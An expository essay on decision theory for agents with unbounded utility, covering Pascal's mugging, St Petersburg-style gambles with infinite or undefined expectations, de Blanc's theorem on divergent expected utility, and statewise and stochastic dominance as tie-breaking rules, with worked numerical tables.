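# Dominance rules for agents with unbounded utility who face tiny chances of huge stakes

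## The mugger's offer and the limits of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent who follows it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the largest sum. The theory runs into trouble when utility has no upper limit, because a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can then outweigh everything else the agent cares about. In some problems the sums are infinite or don't exist, which leaves the options unranked. Decision theorists have proposed dominance rules and some related rules for such agents. An agent who uses one of these rules compares two options piece by piece, at finite levels, without calculating the total expected utility of either.

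### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence some positive probability should wager on God, since eternal life with God has infinite value. Pascal's mugging is a similar problem with finite stakes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote very fast growth. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in the threat, is a tower of exponents with that many threes.

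Disbelieving the stranger is a weak defence. Yudkowsky considered an agent that sets its initial probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis less probability the longer the shortest computer program describing it is. Because "3^^^^3" takes very few symbols to write down, including it in the threat lowers the threat's probability only a little but multiplies the stakes beyond anything physical. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that probability by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3. He worried about an AI that would act on this arithmetic where a person would dismiss it, and he had no satisfactory solution.

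Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and gave it exact numbers. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to come back the next day with double the money in it, then raises the offer to ten times as much, and then to 2,000 times. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the third offer looks profitable. But Pascal reasonably replies that he finds larger promises less believable, and that the mugger is far less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

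The mugger gets around this by asking for a probability before he names the prize. He claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of utility, and asks how likely it is that he both has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would give up one day for an expected 100. Bostrom also rules out the usual reasons for refusing. His Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, does not discount the future, is not averse to risk and has an unbounded utility function. When Pascal wonders whether he might be confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that no infinite values are involved, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

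One response is to dispute the probability. LessWrong's reference page *Pascal's Mugging* describes a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Only one person in 3^^^^3 can settle the fate of that many others, so the probability of being that person should shrink by about the same factor as the stakes grow. If he is right, the mugger can't make paying worthwhile just by naming a larger number. But the proposal is about what to believe, so it doesn't help an agent who has considered the matter and still assigns the mugger's claim a small probability that doesn't shrink fast enough.

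### States, outcomes and options

Decision theorists describe a choice with three ingredients. *States* are the ways the world might be that the agent cannot control. *Outcomes* are what the agent ends up with. An *option* is an available act together with the probabilities it gives to outcomes. The standard illustration, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella means being dry but encumbered, worth 5 units in either state. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is

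EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. Taking the umbrella comes to 5 and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

If the numbers are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. So the numbers must represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The usual way to measure those gaps is to ask about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance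 of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and the gambles the person would accept determine the rest.

### What "unbounded" means

A utility scale is unbounded when every outcome has a finite value but no finite number caps those values. The whole numbers are like this: each one is finite and there is no largest. An unbounded scale is therefore a different thing from a scale with an infinitely good outcome on it, such as Pascal's heaven, and the two raise different problems. (An agent's utility can also be unbounded below, with no limit on how bad things get. Yudkowsky's version trades on that. The offers discussed from here on are rewards.)

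Gambles fix the utility scale, so "my utility is unbounded" is a claim about which gambles the agent would take. Take a sure gain of u units over the status quo and any probability p above zero, however small. If utility has no ceiling, some reward is worth more than u/p, and an agent who maximises expected utility prefers a chance p of that reward to the sure gain. Philosophers call the view that such a reward always exists *fanaticism*. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on utilitarianism.net, gives the example of a charity that offers a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people. It saves 10 people in expectation, so it beats a charity that saves one person for certain. If instead nothing can be more than 10^15 units better than the status quo, a 10^-20 chance of any reward is worth at most 10^-5 of a unit, and the agent would never give up a whole unit for it.

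What it means to call the mugger's reward huge depends on what utility is. Many contemporary decision theorists treat utility as only a summary of preferences. On that view, calling a reward "10^30 units" means that the agent would trade 1 unit for any chance of it better than 10^-30. Someone who is sure they would never make such a trade does not have paradoxical preferences, because either the reward is worth less to them than 10^30 units or expected utility does not represent what they prefer. Other theorists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) classes as realists, think utility measures something further, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness. A realist can grant that 10^30 happy days are 10^30 times as good as one and still ask whether to choose by expectation, so the search for other rules fits more naturally with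 realism.

For many goods, it is hard to see why utility would have a ceiling. If each additional life saved or happy day counts for as much as the one before, total value keeps growing with the number of lives or days. *Decision theory unbound* (*Noûs*, 2024) defends the claim that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

### The running example

The discussion uses one case throughout, with rounder numbers than Bostrom's. A mugger asks an agent for 1 unit of utility. If the agent pays, the mugger delivers a reward of 10^30 units with probability 10^-20, and nothing otherwise. If the agent refuses, nothing changes.

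| | Mugger would deliver (probability 10^-20) | Mugger would not deliver (probability 1 − 10^-20) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10^30 − 1 | −1 | 10^10 − 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying has an expected gain of about 10^10 units, because the promised reward is ten billion times the 10^20 units needed to break even at this probability. But an agent who pays will almost certainly just lose 1 unit. If a different mugger made the same offer every second for as long as the universe has existed, about 4 × 10^17 seconds, an agent who always paid would still have less than a 1 per cent chance of ever collecting.

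Both expectations are finite in the mugging, so expected utility gives a clear verdict, but people are bothered that a tiny probability of a vast payoff decides it. Below, *swamping* refers to this problem, and *stalemate* refers to cases where expected utility gives no verdict because the options' expectations are equally infinite or undefined. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, treats stalemate as the more serious problem, calling the maximising of expectations "less plausible" in cases like the mugging but "intolerably paradoxical" in cases like the St Petersburg gamble.

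### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, which has probability 2^-n, the player receives 2^n units of utility. So the player has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the puzzle in a letter of 1713, with prizes in money. The mathematician Cramér replied in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, that each further coin adds less utility than the last. Cramér calculated that if the utility of money grows as its square root, the game he had described is worth only about 2.9 units. But the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the diminishing value of money, so the modern version, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, has its prizes in utility from the start.

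The expected utility is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Every possible prize is finite, and the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4 units. Still, someone who maximises expected utility would give up any finite sure amount to play. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that people with such preferences cannot assign the gamble the value of any possible outcome, even an infinitely good one. Every finite prize is worth less than the gamble, and a prize better than every finite one would be worth more, since the gamble is sure to pay something finite.

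For anyone who has to choose, the worse problem is that infinite totals stop responding to changes that obviously matter. Double every prize, and each term in the sum becomes 2 where it was 1:

2 + 2 + 2 + … = ∞.

Or leave the prizes alone and let the agent play only if a separate fair coin lands heads, with nothing on tails. Each term drops to 1/2:

1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + … = ∞.

All three gambles have the same expectation, although one is plainly the best and another plainly the worst. An agent who compared only their expectations would have no reason to prefer the doubled game to the halved one.

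The St Petersburg paradox spreads beyond the casino because any positive probability of an infinite expectation itself has infinite expectation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have called the paradox contagious for this reason. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks there is some remote chance that paying the mugger leads to a St Petersburg gamble, and some remote chance that refusing does. Then paying and refusing both have infinite expectation, and the ten billion units that favoured paying make no difference to the comparison. Such beliefs are not exotic. According to LessWrong, Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that every expectation is undefined for one broad class of agents with unbounded utility.

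### Comparing at finite levels

The three St Petersburg games are easy to tell apart if we count only the outcomes in which heads arrives within a fixed number of flips. For 100 flips, these outcomes contribute 100 to the expected utility of the original game, 200 to that of the doubled game and 50 to that of the halved game. For N flips the totals are N, 2N and N/2, so the order never changes. In 2006, Hájek and Harris Nover used a similar idea to argue that the full game is worth any finite price. They considered versions that are called off after ten flips, eleven flips and so on, each of which gives a lower bound on the value of the full game.

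When totals cannot separate two options, then, can a comparison at finite levels do so? There are three ways to make one.

An agent can compare options by what each yields in each possible state of the world. The Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, yields 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game no matter which flip first lands heads, so it is better by this comparison.

An agent can compare two options by asking, for each utility level, which option is more likely to reach it. The Moscow game has the same prizes as the St Petersburg game, but its coin lands heads only 40 per cent of the time, so the chance of winning at least 1,024 units is about 1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent in the St Petersburg game.

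An agent can instead compare running totals up to a cutoff, as with the 100 flips above, then move the cutoff outwards to see whether one option's total stays higher.

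## First step: establish whether there is a tie to break

Before using a dominance rule, an agent should check whether one option already has higher expected utility than the other. If it does, there is no tie for the rule to break. Whether the mugger's offer produces a tie depends on what else the agent believes.

### Three versions of the offer

In the running example, paying has the higher expected utility by about 10^10 units, so an agent who follows expected utility and adds a rule that only breaks ties still pays. Someone who finds that absurd needs a reason to overrule expected utility, or to change the probabilities or utilities used to calculate it.

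The verdict does at least depend on the probability of delivery. If the agent lowers that probability to 10^-30, paying is worth 10^-30 × 10^30 − 1 = 0, and she should be indifferent. Below that, she should refuse. Still, finite rewards can outweigh everything else about as well as infinite ones. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that a finite heaven would have been enough for Pascal. He has finitely many readers, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that reader.

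Now suppose the agent thinks that paying has a 10^-30 chance of leading to a St Petersburg gamble, and that refusing has a 10^-40 chance. The outcomes in which heads arrives within N flips add N × 10^-30 units to the expectation of paying. That sum doesn't reach the 10^10 units from the mugger's own reward until N is 10^40, but it never stops growing. The same is true of refusing, only more slowly. Both expectations are infinite and the agent has a tie, even though paying gives her ten billion times the chance of playing. (If only paying could lead to the gamble, there would be no tie. Expected utility would favour paying by ∞ to 0, which is swamping again.)

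An expectation can also fail to exist. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) gives the standard definition of an expectation as the total of the probability-weighted gains minus the total of the probability-weighted losses. The expectation is infinite if only one of those totals is infinite and undefined if both are, because ∞ − ∞ has no value. Suppose a game uses the same coin, and the player gains 2^n units if the first heads comes on flip n and n is odd, but loses 2^n units if n is even. The probability-weighted gains are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and so are the losses, so the expectation is undefined. The best-known example is the Pasadena game from *Vexing expectations* (2004), whose probability-weighted rewards and penalties add up to different totals depending on their order.

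Expected utility can't rank two options if either expectation is undefined because, as Hájek and Jackson note, an inequality can't hold when one side of it is undefined. If paying has any chance of leading to the alternating game, its expectation is undefined, so expected utility can't rank it against refusing, even though refusing is worth exactly 0.

| What the agent believes | Paying | Refusing | Verdict |
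|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger's offer and nothing else | 10^10 − 1 | 0 | Pay (swamping) |
| Only paying might lead to a St Petersburg gamble | ∞ | 0 | Pay (swamping) |
| Either act might lead to a St Petersburg gamble | ∞ | ∞ | None (stalemate) |
| Paying might lead to the alternating game | undefined | 0 | None (stalemate) |

Under standard arithmetic, infinite expectations all equal +∞, so they tie. Some theorists want to remove the tie by changing the arithmetic. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes infinite values of different sizes, so that one infinite expectation can exceed another.

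### How ordinary acts get infinite expectations

The debate over Pascal's wager suggests that an agent can't avoid ties just by staying away from strange gambles. Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) develops an objection that Antony Duff made in 1986. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of salvation's infinite utility is still infinite, so this *mixed strategy* has the same expectation as wagering outright. So does wagering only if your lottery ticket wins, or only if you see a meteor tunnel through a mountain.

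The problem arises even without the coin. Someone who goes for a beer instead of thinking about God still has some chance of becoming a believer, so going for the beer also has infinite expectation. If every act has some such chance, every act is equally good and practical reasoning is useless. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent gives probability zero only to contradictions, a requirement known as regularity, which would guarantee this chance. But Hájek's argument needs only that the agent in fact gives some positive probability to becoming a believer.

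A remote chance of a St Petersburg gamble has the same effect, although every prize in it is finite. (The exception is an act whose possible losses also add up to infinity, which has an undefined expectation.)

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replied that the strategy of believing only if a die lands on a certain number loses its infinite expectation once the die lands on another. Similarly, a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses. Whatever made it rational to roll makes it rational to roll again, and someone who keeps rolling will end up believing with probability 1, so she might as well believe now. This is a decent answer to people who use dice to avoid the wager. But Monton concedes that it doesn't help with agents who might come to believe without trying, since their everyday lives arguably have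 infinite expectation already. The agent facing the mugger is in that position if refusing leaves her any chance of a St Petersburg gamble.

In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties in the wager by choosing the act that gives the best chance of the prize. This rule is hard to object to when there is only one prize. A 0.9 chance of salvation is surely better than a 0.1 chance, even if both have infinite expected utility. But St Petersburg gambles come in different sizes. Suppose an agent must choose between a 10^-30 chance of the standard game and a 10^-31 chance of a game whose prizes are 1,000 times as large. Applied to the chance of playing, Schlesinger's rule picks the standard game. Yet for any number of flips, the other option contributes 100 times as much expected utility. An agent with unbounded utility needs a tie-breaker that takes account of the prizes as well as the chance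 of playing.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, illustrate how easily a finite expectation becomes infinite. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thinks the mugger has a 1/2^x chance of promising him x days of bliss and a 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)) chance of keeping that promise. Summed over every x, the offer's expected value is a few billionths of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger then claims to have a boss who will send 2^x colleagues to make the same promise. That factor cancels the 1/2^x, so the terms of the sum approach a millionth of a day each and the sum is infinite. Pascal gives the story about the boss a probability of 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, which reduces the terms to about 10^-24 of a day, but the sum is still infinite. He can make it finite by choosing probabilities that fall exponentially, but his only reason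 for choosing them is to make the sum converge, which the mugger calls ad hoc.

### De Blanc's theorem

Pascal's trouble starts when the mugger suggests a new hypothesis. An agent who already takes every computable hypothesis seriously is in trouble from the beginning. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent whose environment works like a machine with a keypad. The agent enters a whole number, the machine returns another, and the agent gets some utility U from the number that comes back. She has tried finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one, k. The theorem makes three assumptions:

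- Her hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. (A function is computable if some program calculates its value for every input.)
- She gives each of those functions a positive probability. The probabilities needn't be computable, but there must be a computable lower limit on them. That is, if we number all possible programs, some program can take the number of a hypothesis and return a positive quantity no larger than its probability.
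- Her utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of entering k is then

EU(k) = Σ p(f) · U(f(k)),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses f and p(f) is the probability of f.

The proof uses a function B that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the programs 0 to x returns on input k, leaving out programs that never finish. Suppose some computable function stayed at or above B from some point onwards. By adding a constant, we could get a computable function F that is above B everywhere. A program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program, number m, returns F(m) on input k. Since m is one of the programs 0 to m, B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

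De Blanc next turns the programs that set these records into hypotheses about the machine. For each j, take the program that returned B(j). The matching hypothesis agrees with every result so far, and on any new input it has the machine return a number whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. How improbable can this hypothesis be? The lower limit on the probabilities is computable, so a program can calculate how fast they are allowed to shrink, and B outgrows that infinitely often. Whenever it does, the hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/B(j), and

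p(f) · |U(f(k))| ≥ (1/B(j)) · B(j) = 1.

The sum has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it can't converge.

This generalizes Yudkowsky's worry about short descriptions of enormous numbers. If every extra bit halves the probability, a 500-bit hypothesis still gets about 3 × 10^-151, which is far too large to offset stakes of 3^^^^3. A harsher penalty for length doesn't help either, if it is computable. Bounded utility functions always give convergent sums, so a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

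More evidence doesn't solve the problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly and chooses between whole policies. The environments that cause the problem are consistent with everything she has observed, so updating on her observations never makes them less probable. If her utility is unbounded above, the expected utility of every computable policy is either +∞ or undefined, and if it is also unbounded below, every expectation is undefined.

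A person who considers only a short list of hypotheses doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The 2009 version also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. It is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The theorem also doesn't cover every utility function that can't be computed. If the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every expectation is finite. De Blanc thinks the simplest way out may be to use a bounded utility function. But an agent with unbounded utility can face stalemates even if the theorem doesn't apply to her, because a remote chance of a single St Petersburg gamble still makes her expectation infinite.

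### Estimates that never settle

In practice, nobody adds up infinitely many terms. An agent lists the likeliest consequences of an act, works out their expected utility, and then adds less likely ones until the total stops changing much. This works when remote possibilities matter less and less. It fails when the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, as in this made-up example:

| Possibility added | Probability | Utility | Running expectation |
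|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consequences | almost 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First remote possibility | 10^-10 | 10^11 | 11 |
| Second | 10^-20 | −10^22 | −89 |
| Third | 10^-30 | 10^33 | 911 |
| Fourth | 10^-40 | −10^44 | −9,089 |
| Fifth | 10^-50 | 10^55 | 90,911 |

On a graph with likely outcomes on the left and unlikely ones on the right, the outcomes would fan out above and below the line of zero utility. The running expectation swings more widely with each new possibility and keeps changing sign. If the list goes on in this way forever, the expectation is undefined. (The good and bad possibilities don't have to be evenly matched. If the good ones always outweighed the bad ones by enough, the total would climb without limit instead.)

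There is no good place for the agent to cut off the list of possibilities. If she ignores everything less likely than 10^-30, the act is worth 911. If she ignores everything less likely than 10^-40, it is worth −9,089. Both values are finite, but in each case the last possibility on the list decides the sign. Cutting the list short therefore avoids a stalemate but leads to swamping.

The mugging has a clear verdict because its list is very short. It contains the mugger's reward for paying and no reward for refusing.

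### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's trick is to mention the remote rewards for paying and leave out those for refusing. They model their proposal on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that other gods might reward other choices. In the dialogue, a stranger asks what would happen if one of the mugger's companions gave Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. That is wildly improbable, but so is the mugger's story. If each remote reward for paying is matched by an equally large and equally probable reward for refusing, Pascal can ignore them all and keep his wallet.

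Small probabilities still count when the chances of better and worse outcomes don't match. A frivolous drive, for example, has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better. Pascal should also step back from the mugger to reduce his own chance of being knocked out. Although the chance of a blow in any given quadrillionth of a second is minute, moving away lowers each of those chances.

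How well do the two sides have to match? Let p be the probability that paying brings the reward of 10^30 units, and r the probability that refusing brings the same reward. Paying then beats refusing by

(p − r) × 10^30 − 1.

With p at 10^-20, paying is still better unless r is at least p − 10^-30. An r smaller than p would therefore have to match it to about ten significant figures, or about twenty if the mugger can raise the reward to 10^40 without changing the probabilities. Since utility has no ceiling, a near match isn't enough to protect the agent against every offer, so she needs r to be at least as large as p.

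Hiller and Hasan's stranger defends a claim that sounds weaker. He allows that some of these possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but says that Pascal has no reason to give either side the greater overall expected value. That is quite plausible. If it means that Pascal should treat the two sides as exactly equal, the remote rewards cancel and refusing wins by 1 unit. But he may have no reason to think them exactly equal either. Suppose he can say only that p and r each lie between 0 and 10^-20. Then the advantage of paying lies between about −10^10 and 10^10, and he can't tell whether paying is better. Hájek and Jackson seem closer to this second view. They imagine giving some credence to random strangers who would reward you for handing over your wallet, and some to strangers who would make you miserable for it, and find it hard to see how the sums would turn out.

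For classical decision theory to tell Pascal to refuse, Hiller and Hasan need the two sides to be equal or the balance to favour refusing. The absence of a reason is not enough. Their stranger more or less admits this when he says that if the two sides were not equivalent, maybe Pascal should take the offer.

The obvious objection is that the mugger has promised Pascal a reward for paying, while nobody has promised him one for refusing. A shady stranger's promise is poor evidence, but even poor evidence can break the tie. If the promise makes a reward for paying one part in a billion more likely than a reward for refusing, p − r is about 10^-29 and paying comes out ahead by about 9 units.

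Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's words are evidence against his claim to have superpowers. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he has them, given that he is trying to get Pascal's wallet, depends on how likely someone with superpowers would be to try that. A being who can hand out quadrillions of happy days has much less use for a wallet than an ordinary con man does. If a con man is 1,000 times as likely to try this, the attempt makes superpowers about 1,000 times less probable.

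I think this reply is right about the mugger's powers, but the verdict also depends on whether someone with such powers, having said he would reward paying, would be more likely to reward paying than refusing. Doubt about his powers makes both rewards from him less likely. It favours refusing only if Pascal also thinks that other powerful beings are at least as likely to reward him for keeping his wallet, which the stranger asserts without much argument.

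Suppose the stranger is right and r is larger than p by, say, 10^-21. Larger offers from the mugger then only strengthen the case for refusing. But a tiny difference between two tiny probabilities still swamps ordinary stakes, so the agent should now be willing to lose almost 10^9 units elsewhere to avoid handing over 1 unit.

Matching the two sides is even harder when there are infinitely many remote rewards. Hiller and Hasan suggest pairing them off one to one. If each side has a finite total, this is ordinary subtraction. If both totals are infinite, the difference in expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and the result of cancelling terms can depend on the order in which the agent lists them. An agent who pairs off rewards in the infinite case is comparing the options piece by piece rather than by their expectations, and she needs a rule for doing so.

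## Comparing options state by state and threshold by threshold

Decision theorists call the state-by-state comparison of options *statewise dominance* and the comparison of their chances of reaching each utility level *stochastic dominance*. Both tests require only a ranking of outcomes, so an agent can use them even when expected utilities are infinite or undefined.

### How to check for dominance

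Let u(A, s) be the utility of option A in state s. A statewise dominates B if

u(A, s) ≥ u(B, s) for every state s, and u(A, s) > u(B, s) for some state s of positive probability.

To check whether option A dominates option B, the agent compares what they yield in each state. If B does better in even one state, A doesn't dominate it.

The states must be detailed enough to fix the outcome of both options. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* discusses a choice between a bet that pays $5 if a coin lands heads and a bet that pays $6 if a die lands on an even number. "Heads" doesn't fix what the die bet pays, so the agent needs four states: heads and even, heads and odd, tails and even, and tails and odd. The coin bet does better in the heads-and-odd state and the die bet does better in the tails-and-even state, so neither bet statewise dominates the other.

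The agent's choice also mustn't affect which state she is in. An agent facing the mugger can't use "the reward arrives" and "no reward arrives" as her states, because the reward arrives only if she pays. If she did, she would wrongly conclude that refusing leaves her 1 unit better off either way. Meacham rules out this division by requiring every state to be compatible with every act. "The mugger would deliver if paid" is a proper state, since it can be true whether or not she pays.

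For the other test, let P(A ≥ x) be the probability that A yields at least x units. A stochastically dominates B if

P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every x, and P(A ≥ x) > P(B ≥ x) for some x.

To compare two options threshold by threshold, the agent lists every utility that either might yield. At each level, she adds up the probabilities of all A's outcomes that are at least that good, does the same for B, and compares the totals. She can skip the levels in between, because the chance of reaching one of them equals the chance of reaching the next level on the list. The die bet stochastically dominates the coin bet because each has a 1/2 chance of paying at least $5, but only the die bet can pay $6.

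If A statewise dominates B, it also stochastically dominates B, since A reaches any given level in every state where B does. The two bets show that the converse is false.

### Why thresholds should count

Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, uses a deck of cards to explain why an agent should care about stochastic dominance when statewise dominance fails. One gamble wins a scooter if the card drawn is red, and another wins it if the card is a diamond. The red gamble statewise dominates the diamond gamble. It does not statewise dominate a gamble that wins on a club, because if a club is drawn, only the club gamble wins. But the club gamble offers the same 1/4 chance of a scooter as the diamond gamble. If options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, a principle Russell calls Stochasticism, then the red gamble must be better than the club gamble too.

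A well-known theorem extends this to any two options whose outcomes have real numbers as utilities. Take a line of length 1 and lay A's outcomes along it from worst to best, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Do the same for B on a parallel line. If A stochastically dominates B, A's outcome is at least as good as B's at every point. Treating the points as states gives two new options with the same probabilities as the old ones, and the new A statewise dominates the new B. (Agents who can't rank some pairs of outcomes need a separate argument, which *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* offers.)

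Stochasticism is the premise most open to attack. Meacham finds it hard to see how using coins rather than dice for a gamble could matter to a person's interests if the chances and prizes are the same. But Russell notes that some theorists, including Seidenfeld and colleagues and Lauwers and Vallentyne, reject the principle in cases involving infinity, which are the cases where an agent with unbounded utility needs a tie-breaker.

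Tarsney has a more direct argument for stochastic dominance. Suppose someone wants to choose the dominated option because it might turn out very well. Whatever level of value she has in mind, the dominating option is at least as likely to reach it. If she wants to avoid the dominating option because it might turn out badly, the dominated option is at least as likely to turn out that badly. This seems right, and it is hard to think of a reason for choosing a dominated option that the argument doesn't answer.

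### Doubling the St Petersburg prizes

*Infinite Ethics 101* (Sempere, 2022) illustrates both tests by comparing a St Petersburg gamble with one whose prizes are twice as large. Both gambles have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expectations can't rank one above the other.

If the same coin decides both games, statewise dominance breaks the tie in favor of the doubled game, which pays more in every state. If the first heads comes on flip one, the original game pays 2 and the doubled game pays 4. If it comes on flip two, they pay 4 and 8, on flip three 8 and 16, and so on.

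Now give each game its own coin. A state has to specify both results, and in some states the original game pays more. If its first heads comes on flip 5 and the doubled game's comes on flip 1, the original pays 32 and the doubled game only 4. In general the original pays more whenever its coin takes at least two flips longer than the other, which happens with probability

(1/2 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 1/8) + (1/8 × 1/16) + … = 1/6.

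So neither game statewise dominates the other. But the doubled game still stochastically dominates the original:

| Chance of winning at least | Original game | Doubled game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 | 1 |
| 4 units | 1/2 | 1 |
| 8 units | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 16 units | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2^k units (k ≥ 2) | 1/2^(k−1) | 1/2^(k−2) |

From 4 units upwards, the doubled game is twice as likely to reach each prize. (Sempere's post gives half the correct probability for every threshold above the lowest, but this doesn't change which game dominates.)

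A graph makes it easier to see how one gamble can be better than another even though both have infinite expected utility. The horizontal axis shows the thresholds, and the vertical axis shows the chance of reaching each one. For a gamble with no losses, the expected utility is the area under the curve. The original game has an area of 2 between 0 and 2 units, 1 between 2 and 4, 1 between 4 and 8, and so on without end. The doubled game's area is infinite too, but its curve is never below the original's and is above it for every threshold over 2.

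The tests also work when the options differ in the chance of playing. Suppose one option is to play the original game for certain, and another is to play it only if a separate fair coin lands heads. If both options use the same St Petersburg flips, playing for certain gives the same prize when the separate coin lands heads and more when it lands tails, so it statewise dominates. If they use different flips, playing for certain stochastically dominates, because for every prize, its chance of winning at least that much is twice as high.

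Playing the original game for certain also stochastically dominates a 1/2 chance of playing the doubled game. The half chance gives a 1/4 probability of 4 units, a 1/8 probability of 8 and so on, exactly as the original game does. In the remaining 1/2, the original pays 2 units and the half chance pays nothing. If the prizes are quadrupled instead of doubled, neither option dominates, because the original is more likely to pay at least 2 units but the half chance is more likely to pay at least 8.

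Dominance can also rank options with undefined expectations, such as the Pasadena and Altadena games. In the Pasadena game, a player whose first heads comes on flip n wins 2^n/n units if n is odd and loses 2^n/n units if n is even. The Altadena game, which Meacham also discusses, pays 1 unit more in every case. If both games use the same coin flips, the Altadena game statewise dominates the Pasadena game. If they use different coins, the Altadena game's chance of paying at least x equals the Pasadena game's chance of paying at least x − 1. That chance is never lower than the Pasadena game's chance of paying at least x, and for some x it is higher, so the Altadena game still stochastically dominates.

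### Dominance as a backup

Sempere proposes that agents keep using expected utility where it works and turn to statewise or stochastic dominance where it doesn't. He is responding to Tarsney's suggestion that stochastic dominance could replace expected utility altogether, a suggestion Sempere calls absurd.

For any two options with finite expectations, the backup can't conflict with the main rule. As Tarsney points out, a dominating option then always has the higher expected utility. In terms of the graph, a curve that is never lower and somewhere higher has more area under it. (Combining two rules can still cause contradictions when an agent compares more than two options.)

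The backup's weakness is that it often fails to rank two options. Sempere shows this by slightly changing his own example. Option A gives 100 units with probability 1/2, 2 units with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, 8 with probability 1/16 and so on. Option B is the ordinary St Petersburg gamble, with its 1/2 chance of 2 units, 1/4 chance of 4 and so on. Except at probability 1/2, each prize in B is twice the prize A gives with the same probability.

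| Chance of winning at least | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 | 1 |
| 4 units | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 units | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| 100 units | 65/128 | 1/64 |
| 128 units | 1/128 | 1/64 |
| 256 units | 1/256 | 1/128 |

B is twice as likely as A to reach any threshold above 100 units. But A has one better prize near the bottom, which makes it more likely to reach any threshold above 2 and up to 100, so neither option stochastically dominates the other. Even if both options use the same coin, B doesn't dominate state by state, because A gives more whenever the first flip lands heads.

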